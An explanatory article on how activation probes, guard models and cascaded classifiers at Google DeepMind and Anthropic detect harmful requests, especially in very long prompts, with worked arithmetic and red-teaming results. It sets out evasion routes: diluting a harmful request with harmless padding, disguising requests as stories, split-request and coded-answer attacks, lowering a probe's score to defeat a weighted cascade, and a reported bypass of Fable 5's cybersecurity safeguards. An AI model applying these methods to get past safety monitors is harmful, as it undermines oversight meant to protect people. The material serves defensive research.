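A user can put a harmful request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, such as the code of a whole software project. An activation probe scores each token, and a pooling rule combines those scores into one score for the whole text. Depending on the pooling rule, the probe may score the harmful tokens correctly and still fail to flag the text.

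### How fast the signal fades

Suppose a request contains 20 harmful tokens that score +4 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any text with a pooled score above zero. With n harmless tokens, the plain mean is

(20 · 4 − n) / (20 + n)

This reaches zero at n = 80, so a paragraph of harmless text is enough to hide the request.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A completely harmless text has a mean of −1, and adding the harmful request raises it by 100 / (20 + n), where n is the number of harmless tokens. That is 0.1 when n is 980, but about 0.0001 when n is 900,000. Two harmless texts on different subjects could easily differ by more than that.

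Softmax pooling uses a weighted mean in which some tokens count for more than others. If each harmful token gets r times the weight of a harmless one, the pooled score is

(20 · 4r − n) / (20r + n)

and it reaches zero at n = 80r. The ratio r grows exponentially with the gap between the tokens' attention scores. A gap of 6 gives r = e⁶, or about 403, so the pooled score stays positive until there are about 32,000 harmless tokens. With 900,000 harmless tokens, r would have to exceed 11,250, which takes a gap of about 9.3. Softmax pooling therefore delays dilution a great deal but doesn't prevent it.

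A maximum uses only the highest token score, which is at least 4 here no matter how much harmless text surrounds the request. But one harmless token with a stray high score is enough to cause a false alarm. If this happens with probability p at each harmless token, independently of the others, the false positive rate for a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in a million, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token texts. Lowering that 59% to 1% would require a p of about one in 90 million.

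Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum removes isolated spikes. If one harmless token scores +6 and its neighbours score −1, a ten-token window containing it averages (6 − 9) / 10 = −0.3, which is below the threshold. The 20 harmful tokens fill entire windows, which average 4 regardless of the rest of the text.

Two stray tokens in the same window would still cause a false alarm, since the window would average 0.4. If strays were independent and occurred once per million tokens, two would share a window in only about eight of every million texts of 900,000 tokens. Real strays tend to cluster, because a harmless passage about computer security can raise the scores of many neighbouring tokens. Windows can also miss harmful tokens that are far apart, because a window that contains only one or two of them is diluted by its harmless tokens.

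### The pooling rules in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues compared several pooling rules in their January 2026 study of probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the formulas below, x_j is the model's hidden state at token j, from a layer halfway through the model, and n is the number of tokens.

The mean probe has a single learned list of weights, w:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

The moving-average probe uses the same token scores but keeps a running average, E, and takes its highest value:

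E_j = α(w·x_j) + (1 − α)E_{j−1}, f = max E_j

The average E starts at zero. Because α is 0.5, the newest token's score gets half the weight, so the scores are smoothed very little. A stray token that scores +6 after a long run of −1 scores raises the average to 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · (−1) = 2.5, which still causes a false alarm.

The remaining probes first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, which turns x_j into y_j. They then use several heads, normally ten, which are part of the probe and separate from the attention heads of the monitored model. Each head h has a value vector, v_h, that scores tokens for harm. The attention probe also has a query vector, q_h, that determines how much each token counts:

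f = Σ_h [Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)]

MultiMax replaces the weighted average with each head's highest value:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The rolling-window probe computes the attention-weighted average over only the ten tokens that end at position t, then takes the highest window. For one head, this is

r_t = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j), f = max r_t

where both sums run from j = t − 9 to t. The window idea comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who used plain averages over 40 tokens.

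All these probes can process a text token by token without rereading it. The rolling-window probe needs to store only the last ten tokens' scores and the highest window so far. Even the attention probe can update its average, A, with each new token:

A_new = A + β(v − A)

Here v is the new token's value and β is its share of all the attention weight so far. Total computation therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and memory use stays constant.

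### Training and test data

Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples, none of them long: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually become malicious. For each kind of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They also used this set to choose the threshold. The set contained only short prompts, so a probe had to generalise to long texts without any adjustment for length.

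No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test prompts also differ in kind from those in the other two sets. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in the test set are all about coding, while none of the harmless prompts in the validation set are.

The researchers made long harmless prompts by combining ordinary coding requests with public code repositories on related subjects. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

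The paper excludes 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appear in the training data. This leaves 436, though its table of dataset sizes still lists 1,718 for the test alone. Nearly all the published miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231, so the test probably used about 231 attacks. If so, a difference of 0.4 percentage points represents one text.

### Results on long prompts

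| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |

The mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, which matches the arithmetic. One passage in the paper describes attention probes as "overtriggering" on long texts, which would mean they raise too many false alarms. But in the paper's table, they raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of long attacks.

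The attention probe probably failed because its training didn't require it to learn a larger ratio between the weights of harmful and harmless tokens. In the earlier example, a weight ratio of 403 is enough for any text up to 32,000 tokens. A probe trained only on shorter texts could learn such a ratio, make few errors in training and still fail at 900,000 tokens.

Mean pooling may not cause all the mean probe's errors. On a separate group of public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a standard logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to a training setup tuned for larger probes. This could explain some missed short attacks, but it is unlikely to explain the jump from 13.69% to 99.13% on long ones.

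MultiMax missed fewer long attacks than short ones, even though long attacks should be harder to find. Additional text can only raise a maximum, so some of MultiMax's detections may have come from stray tokens in the code instead of the harmful request. It also flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts but only 0.3% of short ones, which supports this explanation.

The number of heads also affects false alarms. MultiMax adds up each head's highest value, and these values can come from harmless tokens hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. With 20 heads instead of 10, it flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, while the rolling-window probe's rate fell slightly, from 1.23% to 1.0%. Some of MultiMax's increase may be due to chance, because probes that use this kind of maximum varied widely between random starting points.

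The choice of threshold also explains some of the differences. In an earlier version of the comparison, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight, which led to stricter thresholds. The rolling-window probe then missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts, while MultiMax missed 3.90% and flagged 3.33%. The mean and attention probes still missed more than 90%.

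Language models instructed to detect attacks also missed some in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%, nearly five times its miss rate on short attacks.

### Training on long texts instead

Another option is to keep the attention probe and train it on long texts. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the probe missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts. Attention pooling can therefore work on texts this long if the probe is trained on them.

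But training cost 22 times as much. The activations of a long text take up a lot of memory. If each token's activations were 4,096 two-byte numbers, a text of 900,000 tokens would need about 7.4 gigabytes. The full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of the researchers' accelerator chips, so they had to build a system that moved data in and out during training.

A company that trains one probe could probably manage this, but it becomes a serious obstacle for researchers comparing many designs, each from 100 random starting points. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

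Both AlphaEvolve designs that the researchers chose for the comparison use a maximum, which the system found without seeing MultiMax. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest value across the text. Its weighted test error was 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long texts. AlphaEvolve trained its candidates on short texts but used some long ones to score them, so the design had more help with length than the rolling-window probe did.

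### Why no probe won on every test

The researchers also tested the probes on other kinds of change from the training data:

| Judge | Malicious conversations missed | Similar harmless conversations flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 29.34% | 4.92% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
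| Moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| MultiMax | 30.50% | 3.28% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve | 32.05% | 6.56% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 19.67% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The moving-average probe caught most malicious conversations but also flagged three quarters of the harmless ones, so it may simply be more likely to flag any discussion of security. The rates for harmless conversations correspond to whole numbers out of 61, so one conversation changes them by 1.64 percentage points.

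Kramár and colleagues suspect that results varied so much because requests for cyberattacks closely resemble legitimate questions about security and programming. Results also varied because different pooling rules suit different kinds of harm. Taking the maximum over short windows works well when one passage contains the whole request. It is less suited to a conversation that becomes harmful only when several turns are combined, unless the model's hidden states in the later turns already reflect the combination.

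McKenzie and colleagues found such a difference on ordinary, shorter texts. Mean, softmax and attention pooling detected high-stakes conversations better than a maximum, with or without windows. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. But on one set of medical records, the maximum did nearly as well as the others, perhaps because individual words were enough to indicate the stakes.

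*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found the reverse in a study of probes that detect false statements in models' answers. Max pooling had the highest average score in all six tests on long answers. With Mistral-Nemo, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This fits with dilution, since a long answer can be correct except for a few false details.

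Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe because it did well overall and gave fairly stable results. When they resampled their results to simulate repeated training, the rolling-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so the study doesn't establish which of the two is better.

In the paper's table, one version of the rolling-window probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probes came close to these models at a tiny fraction of the cost but didn't beat them, although the paper's text says that this version outperformed all the language models.

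### Disguised requests

Better pooling helps only if the harmful tokens already get high scores. To test requests without such obvious tokens, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a narrative. Rewriting could make a request harmless, so they also got an answer to the original request from a Gemini model without safety training. A rewritten attack counted only if another model judged its answer at least as harmful as the answer to the original.

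The selected probe missed 42.46% of these disguised requests, compared with 8.58% of the short attacks in their original form. The probe probably assigned low scores to the narrative itself, in which case no method of combining those scores would detect the requests. Dilution is unlikely to be the main reason, because the requests weren't especially long.

The attacker in this test was also fairly simple, since it made only one attempt per request. In an earlier version it had up to ten attempts and learned after each whether it had got past the judge, but this worked no better than ten independent first attempts. Improving the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve raised its single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite arguments that doing so may be impossible.

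### Splitting the text for a guard model

A guard model usually gives one verdict on a whole text, so there are no token scores to pool. Chen and colleagues instead split the text into consecutive chunks of 64 to 512 words and have the guard judge each chunk separately. The text counts as unsafe if any chunk does. This is like taking a maximum over windows, with the guard's verdict in place of an average score.

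One of their experiments supports the reasoning behind this. When six guards were given only the harmful passage, they caught 70.2% of harmful texts, compared with 47.8% when given the full text. When given an equal amount of randomly chosen text, they caught 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful passage stays in it.

The full method first runs the guard on the whole text and checks it in chunks only if the guard judges it safe. It chooses the chunk size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. On held-out examples from the researchers' main test, the average F1 of the six guards rose from 64.9% to 82.0%. As texts grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, F1 fell from 82.7% to 40.2% without chunks, but only from 85.0% to 79.4% with them. Sharpening selected attention heads inside the guards raised the average F1 to 76.4% and added little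 computation.

Splitting a text into chunks can multiply false alarms, just as taking the maximum over tokens can. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless chunks, independently of each other, it would flag 12% of harmless texts of this length. F1 takes false alarms into account, but two of the five test sets contain only attacks. On one of these, all six guards caught 100% of the attacks when the texts were split into chunks, but this result doesn't show how many harmless texts they would flag.

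The benefit also depends on the guard. Averaged over all five test sets, splitting texts into chunks raised the scores of two Nemotron guards by about 40 points but left PolyGuard's almost unchanged, because PolyGuard already handled long texts fairly well. On long responses, splitting slightly lowered PolyGuard's F1.

### Anthropic's training loss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei, Sharma and colleagues, describes a probe that judges an answer while the model is still writing it. The probe is part of the successor to Anthropic's earlier classifiers. It must produce a score at every token, but its training data have only one label for each exchange (a prompt and its answer).

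The first part of the solution is to average the token scores, z, over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ z_{t−k}, for k from 0 to M − 1

M is 16, so a single stray token has only a sixteenth of its original effect. The second part is a loss that counts some positions more than others:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and σ turns a score into a probability. The sum in the weight runs over all positions s. The temperature τ works as it does in Attention Sharpening, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

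The weights matter because a harmful exchange can start harmlessly. Suppose the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and +3, and only the last position contains harm. An ordinary average of the three penalties would give a loss of about 2.7, mostly from the low scores on the harmless opening. Training would then push those scores up, even though they are correct. The softmax weights give the last position 99.8% of the weight, so the loss is only about 0.06 and training barely changes the opening scores.

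If the whole exchange is harmless and the probe produces the same scores, the +3 is a false alarm. The weighted loss is then about 3.0, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary average. The larger loss suits a judge that stops an answer as soon as one score is too high, because a single false alarm would cut off a harmless answer.

In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try this average during training.

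They tested their choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the model. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. These were the main ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time:

- Without either window averaging or softmax weights, more attacks succeeded than in any other version. Adding one of them helped, and using both worked best.
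- A window of around 16 tokens gave the best results. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse.
- A loss based on the highest score so far did worse than the softmax-weighted loss, even when the researchers introduced the maximum gradually. With a maximum, only the top-scoring position provides a training signal at each step, which can make learning harder.
- Reading all the layers of the model reduced successful attacks to about 1.4%, and using fewer layers let more through.

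The researchers cut off all exchanges at 20,000 tokens, so these tests don't show how the probe handles prompts as long as Gemini's.

### How the two laboratories' choices compare

| | Google DeepMind's selected probe | Anthropic's probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | The prompt | The exchange, as the model writes its answer |
| Layers it reads | One in the middle | All |
| Token score | Small neural network with ten heads | Linear |
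| Local average | Attention-weighted, over ten tokens | Plain, over 16 tokens in training; moving average in use |
| Final decision | Highest window against a threshold | Flags as soon as the average passes a threshold |
| Training loss | One penalty per text | Weighted penalties at every position |
| Longest texts in the tests | About a million tokens | 20,000 tokens |

The two final decisions are more similar than they look, because Anthropic's probe in effect also takes a maximum of local averages. An answer passes only if its highest local average stays below the threshold. This should keep a short harmful passage from being averaged out in a long text, but longer texts could also trigger more false alarms.

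The number of layers a probe reads affects how laboratories train it. Kramár and colleagues save activations to disk once and reuse them for every new design, which is practical because their probes read only one layer. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, so saving the activations would take far more space. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training and test several probes at once.

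He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, compared both approaches on three open models in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained the probes to detect requests about chemical weapons and measured performance with a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. They also tested their own method, Top-K, which averages the eight highest-scoring windows during training instead of using softmax weights.

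| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rolling-window probe | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Anthropic's window average and weighted loss | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Top-K | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| Top-K with a variance penalty | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

Anthropic's method did better than Google's on all three models. But the study's exchanges about weapons averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so the comparison didn't test the very long prompts Google designed its probe for. The researchers also trained their own versions of both probes on these open models, so the results may not carry over to Gemini and Claude.

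He and colleagues argue that both earlier methods rely too much on a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term in a harmless conversation can cause a false alarm. Top-K is supposed to require evidence from several windows, but each token belongs to 16 overlapping windows, so one stray token can raise all eight of the highest-scoring ones. The improvement may therefore have another cause, such as a training signal that reaches more positions. On Llama, Top-K's lead over Anthropic's method was smaller than the variation between its own training runs.

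The variance penalty discourages uneven scores among suspicious windows in harmless exchanges only. It improved all three methods, but applying it to harmful exchanges as well usually made results worse. Harmful content can appear in several separate places, so uneven scores in harmful exchanges may be correct.

Even with these changes, long harmless conversations full of technical terms caused false alarms, because many neighbouring windows scored high together. He and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the probe. They warn that such attackers could surround harmful content with enough harmless text to weaken the signal within each window.

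## Judging the whole exchange, in stages

Short windows and chunks help a judge find a harmful passage in a long text, but not harm that appears only when the prompt and answer are read together.

### Harm that neither side shows alone

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers used two guard models, one that read the prompt and one that read the chatbot's answer as it was being written. Cunningham and colleagues tested this arrangement further and found two kinds of attack that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces within the prompt, and the chatbot joins them as it answers. In an output obfuscation attack, the chatbot words a harmful answer so that it seems harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the prompt.

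These attacks also make the chatbot worse at its task. The researchers used two attacks that combined split requests with disguised answers to ask Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. An attacker who extracts dangerous instructions this way may therefore get wrong ones. But the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

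### The first generation

"Constitutional Classifiers" are named after their constitution, a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The 2025 version for chemical weapons, for example, allows explaining high-school chemistry but blocks helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests and answers that cover the rules. They created variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks, and added attacks that a model had generated. They then trained the two guards on all of this and on ordinary harmless texts.

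They had anticipated part of the problem of using separate guards. They trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code or ask for an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt. But if it missed such a prompt, the output classifier could not make up for the mistake.

The 2025 results come from two different systems. The researchers invited 405 people to try to break the first, a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it also refused many harmless requests. The second system was more practical, raising refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of a similar human effort.

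Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need help with nearly all of them.

### How an exchange classifier works

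Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it:

1. Before the chatbot answers, the classifier scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would.
2. As the chatbot writes, the classifier receives the new tokens in batches and scores the whole exchange up to that point.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

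In a causal model, later tokens can't change the states of earlier ones, so the classifier can store its results for the earlier tokens and process only each new batch. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 500, which arrive in ten batches of 50. The classifier processes each token once, or 2,500 in all. If it instead read the prompt and then reread the whole conversation after every batch, it would process 24,750.

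An exchange classifier has an advantage against both split requests and coded answers. When a chatbot joins the pieces of a split request, its output often resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. A coded answer is easier to recognise beside the prompt that introduced the code.

The researchers didn't need to train a model specially for this, because their input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well when it received the answer. The new system still cost 50% more than the old one, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

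Reading the prompt also exposes the exchange classifier to any false claims of authority, reassuring preambles or padding in the prompt. The red-teaming results don't measure this effect separately. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could keep an output classifier alongside the exchange classifier, which might offset this weakness, but they tested the exchange classifier alone.

### What the red-teaming established

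Anthropic paid red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it, to attack each version. They had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a list of expected details, and the attack succeeded on that question if the answer scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

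| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

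Per query, red-teamers found less than half as many vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers. This is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is more robust, because they found only 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems. If both were equally hard to break, we would expect about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities to be in the exchange classifier, and we would see two or fewer, as happened here, about a quarter of the time.

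The later systems also judge whole exchanges, and together the three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate matched that of the separate classifiers, a result this low would occur less than 5% of the time. This is better evidence, but the later systems used newer classifiers, and Anthropic changed the prizes and replaced four of the eight questions. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent, although one person might find several related ones.

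The guarded models differ as well. Even without classifiers, Claude Opus 4 might refuse more harmful requests than Sonnet 3.7, or it might be better at understanding requests that are disguised in complicated ways. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. They could have tested this by putting both sets of classifiers around the same model.

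Red-teamers also found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each by their own reports, but only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Some evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that monitoring the answer as well as the prompt helps. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) studied attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. With a check on the prompt already in place, adding a probe that reads the model's internal states as it answers lowered the attacks' success rate from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. The attacks used standard templates, so these results don't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

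### Cascades with two thresholds

Monitoring every exchange with a large classifier is expensive, and most exchanges are obviously harmless. In a cascade, a cheap judge screens everything and passes selected cases to a costlier one. Kramár and colleagues built one for Gemini with a probe as the cheap judge and a language model as the costly one. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score, f:

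- If f ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If τ₁ < f < τ₂, the language model decides.
- If f ≥ τ₂, the system flags the prompt.

Suppose the language model costs one cent per prompt and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that. Judging 10,000 prompts with the language model alone costs $100. If the probe runs on all of them first and only 800 go on to the language model, the language model costs $8 and the probe costs one cent.

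A cascade can also make fewer mistakes than either judge alone. Suppose the probe makes 5 errors on the 9,200 prompts where its score is clear and 30 on the 800 where its score is doubtful, while the language model makes 15 on the clear prompts and 10 on the doubtful ones. Alone, the probe makes 35 errors and the language model makes 25. The cascade makes only 15, because it uses each judge on the prompts where that judge makes fewer errors.

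This seems to have happened with Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. That cascade probably passed on fewer cases, since running Flash on 8% of the prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, assuming they were of average length.

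Passing still more cases to Flash eventually increased the error, presumably because Flash then overruled correct judgments by the probe. Flash also gave better results than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to put them at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal threshold. The researchers found better options by varying the two independently. This makes sense because their error measure penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic more than missed attacks, so the range where a second opinion helps most needn't be symmetrical.

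The small improvement in accuracy over a single judge is uncertain. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers picked the best points on the curve using the test results, which tends to make those points look slightly better than they are. They don't consider this selection a serious problem because they varied only one parameter. The large saving in cost is much better established. This cascade also judges only prompts, so it can't catch harm that first appears in the answer.

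### Anthropic's cascades

In Anthropic's system, a score above the first judge's threshold sends the exchange to a second stage, which blocks it only if its score there passes another threshold. The first judge can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing, since a false alarm uses some computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

In Anthropic's first cascade, both judges were exchange classifiers. The second was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first cost about a third as much to run. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two judges and p is the share of exchanges that reach the second, the average cost per exchange is

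C = c₁ + p · c₂

With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 1/3 and p = 0.1, C is about 0.43. The first judge accounts for 77% of it, so reducing c₁ would lower C far more than reducing c₂ by the same percentage.

Cunningham and colleagues report that this system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier would have used three times less without a cascade, partly because of more efficient software. The cascade therefore reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 that the formula implies.

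They then replaced the first judge with their probe, which uses almost no computation. In use, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so C falls to about 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction they report. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

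### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

The probe also takes part in the final decision. When it passes an exchange on, the system combines the two judges' scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Averaging judges helps most when they make different mistakes. The Haiku classifier's ranking of exchanges from earlier red-teaming agreed less with the probe's ranking than with a second text classifier's. Combining the Haiku classifier with the probe also let through fewer attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the probe takes far less compute to run.

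The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons using the test data, which slightly favours the combinations. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the improvement. The probe did, however, flag more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal states. The low correlation between probes and text classifiers doesn't establish this. Red-teamers probably wrote many of the earlier attacks to get past text classifiers, so a probe that nobody had yet attacked would have an advantage. Google's probe also missed many requests disguised as stories, so internal states don't always reveal disguised harm.

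Red-teaming of the final system is a better test, because people attacked the probe and the classifier together. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced only about one universal jailbreak, with a roughly one-in-three chance of none.

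No participant in the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade without a probe found a universal jailbreak either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore doesn't show that none exists.

In a shadow deployment in December 2025, the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But in the 2026 comparison, Anthropic's own version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused slightly less than the final system. These rates come from different periods and guarded models, so small differences between them may not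 mean much.

### What the first stage lets through

The second judge can correct the first judge's false alarms but not its misses, because it receives only the exchanges that the first judge flags. If the first judge flags a share a of attacks and the second catches a share b of those, the cascade catches a · b of all attacks. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.99, that is about 94%. If attackers find a disguise that lowers a to 0.60, the cascade catches at most 60% of attacks, even with a perfect second judge.

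At its normal threshold, Google's probe missed about twice as many of the requests disguised as stories as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In a cascade, some of the probe's misses would score between the two thresholds and go to Flash, but any that scored below the lower threshold would pass without reaching Flash.

Developers can reduce the problem by setting the first threshold low. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. This works only to the extent that future attacks resemble those. Their probe also monitors the whole answer, so an exchange that seems harmless at the start can still reach the second judge later.

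The weighted average creates a less obvious weakness in Anthropic's final system, because the probe's score still has 55% of the weight after the probe sends an exchange to the second stage. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above zero, and the Haiku classifier gives a harmful exchange a score of 2. If the probe's score is 1, the final score is 1.45 and the system blocks the exchange. If an attacker lowers the probe's score to −2, the final score is −0.2 and the system allows it. The system can therefore allow an exchange that the probe has sent to the second stage and the Haiku classifier has scored as harmful.

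The first judge can check for a topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade at OpenAI whose first stage determines only whether the content relates to biology. A reassuring tone or a claimed profession should have little effect on that decision, because neither changes the topic. But every legitimate biology question then takes extra compute to run through the second stage, and someone could still get past the first stage by disguising the topic.

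The first stage's misses are hard to measure in real use. An operator could send a random sample of passed exchanges to the second judge, but harmful exchanges are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and the first judge misses a tenth of these, a sample of 100,000 passed exchanges would contain only about one miss. Red-teaming gives more information per exchange, but only about the attacks people think to try.

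Good judges can also fail because of the software around them. In the 2025 red-teaming, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak, so they recommend testing both the classifiers and the complete system.

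### The safeguards in use since June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes from internal and external red-teaming that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

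Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the severity of the bypass. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new technique, because it covers only one known technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine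 coding and debugging.

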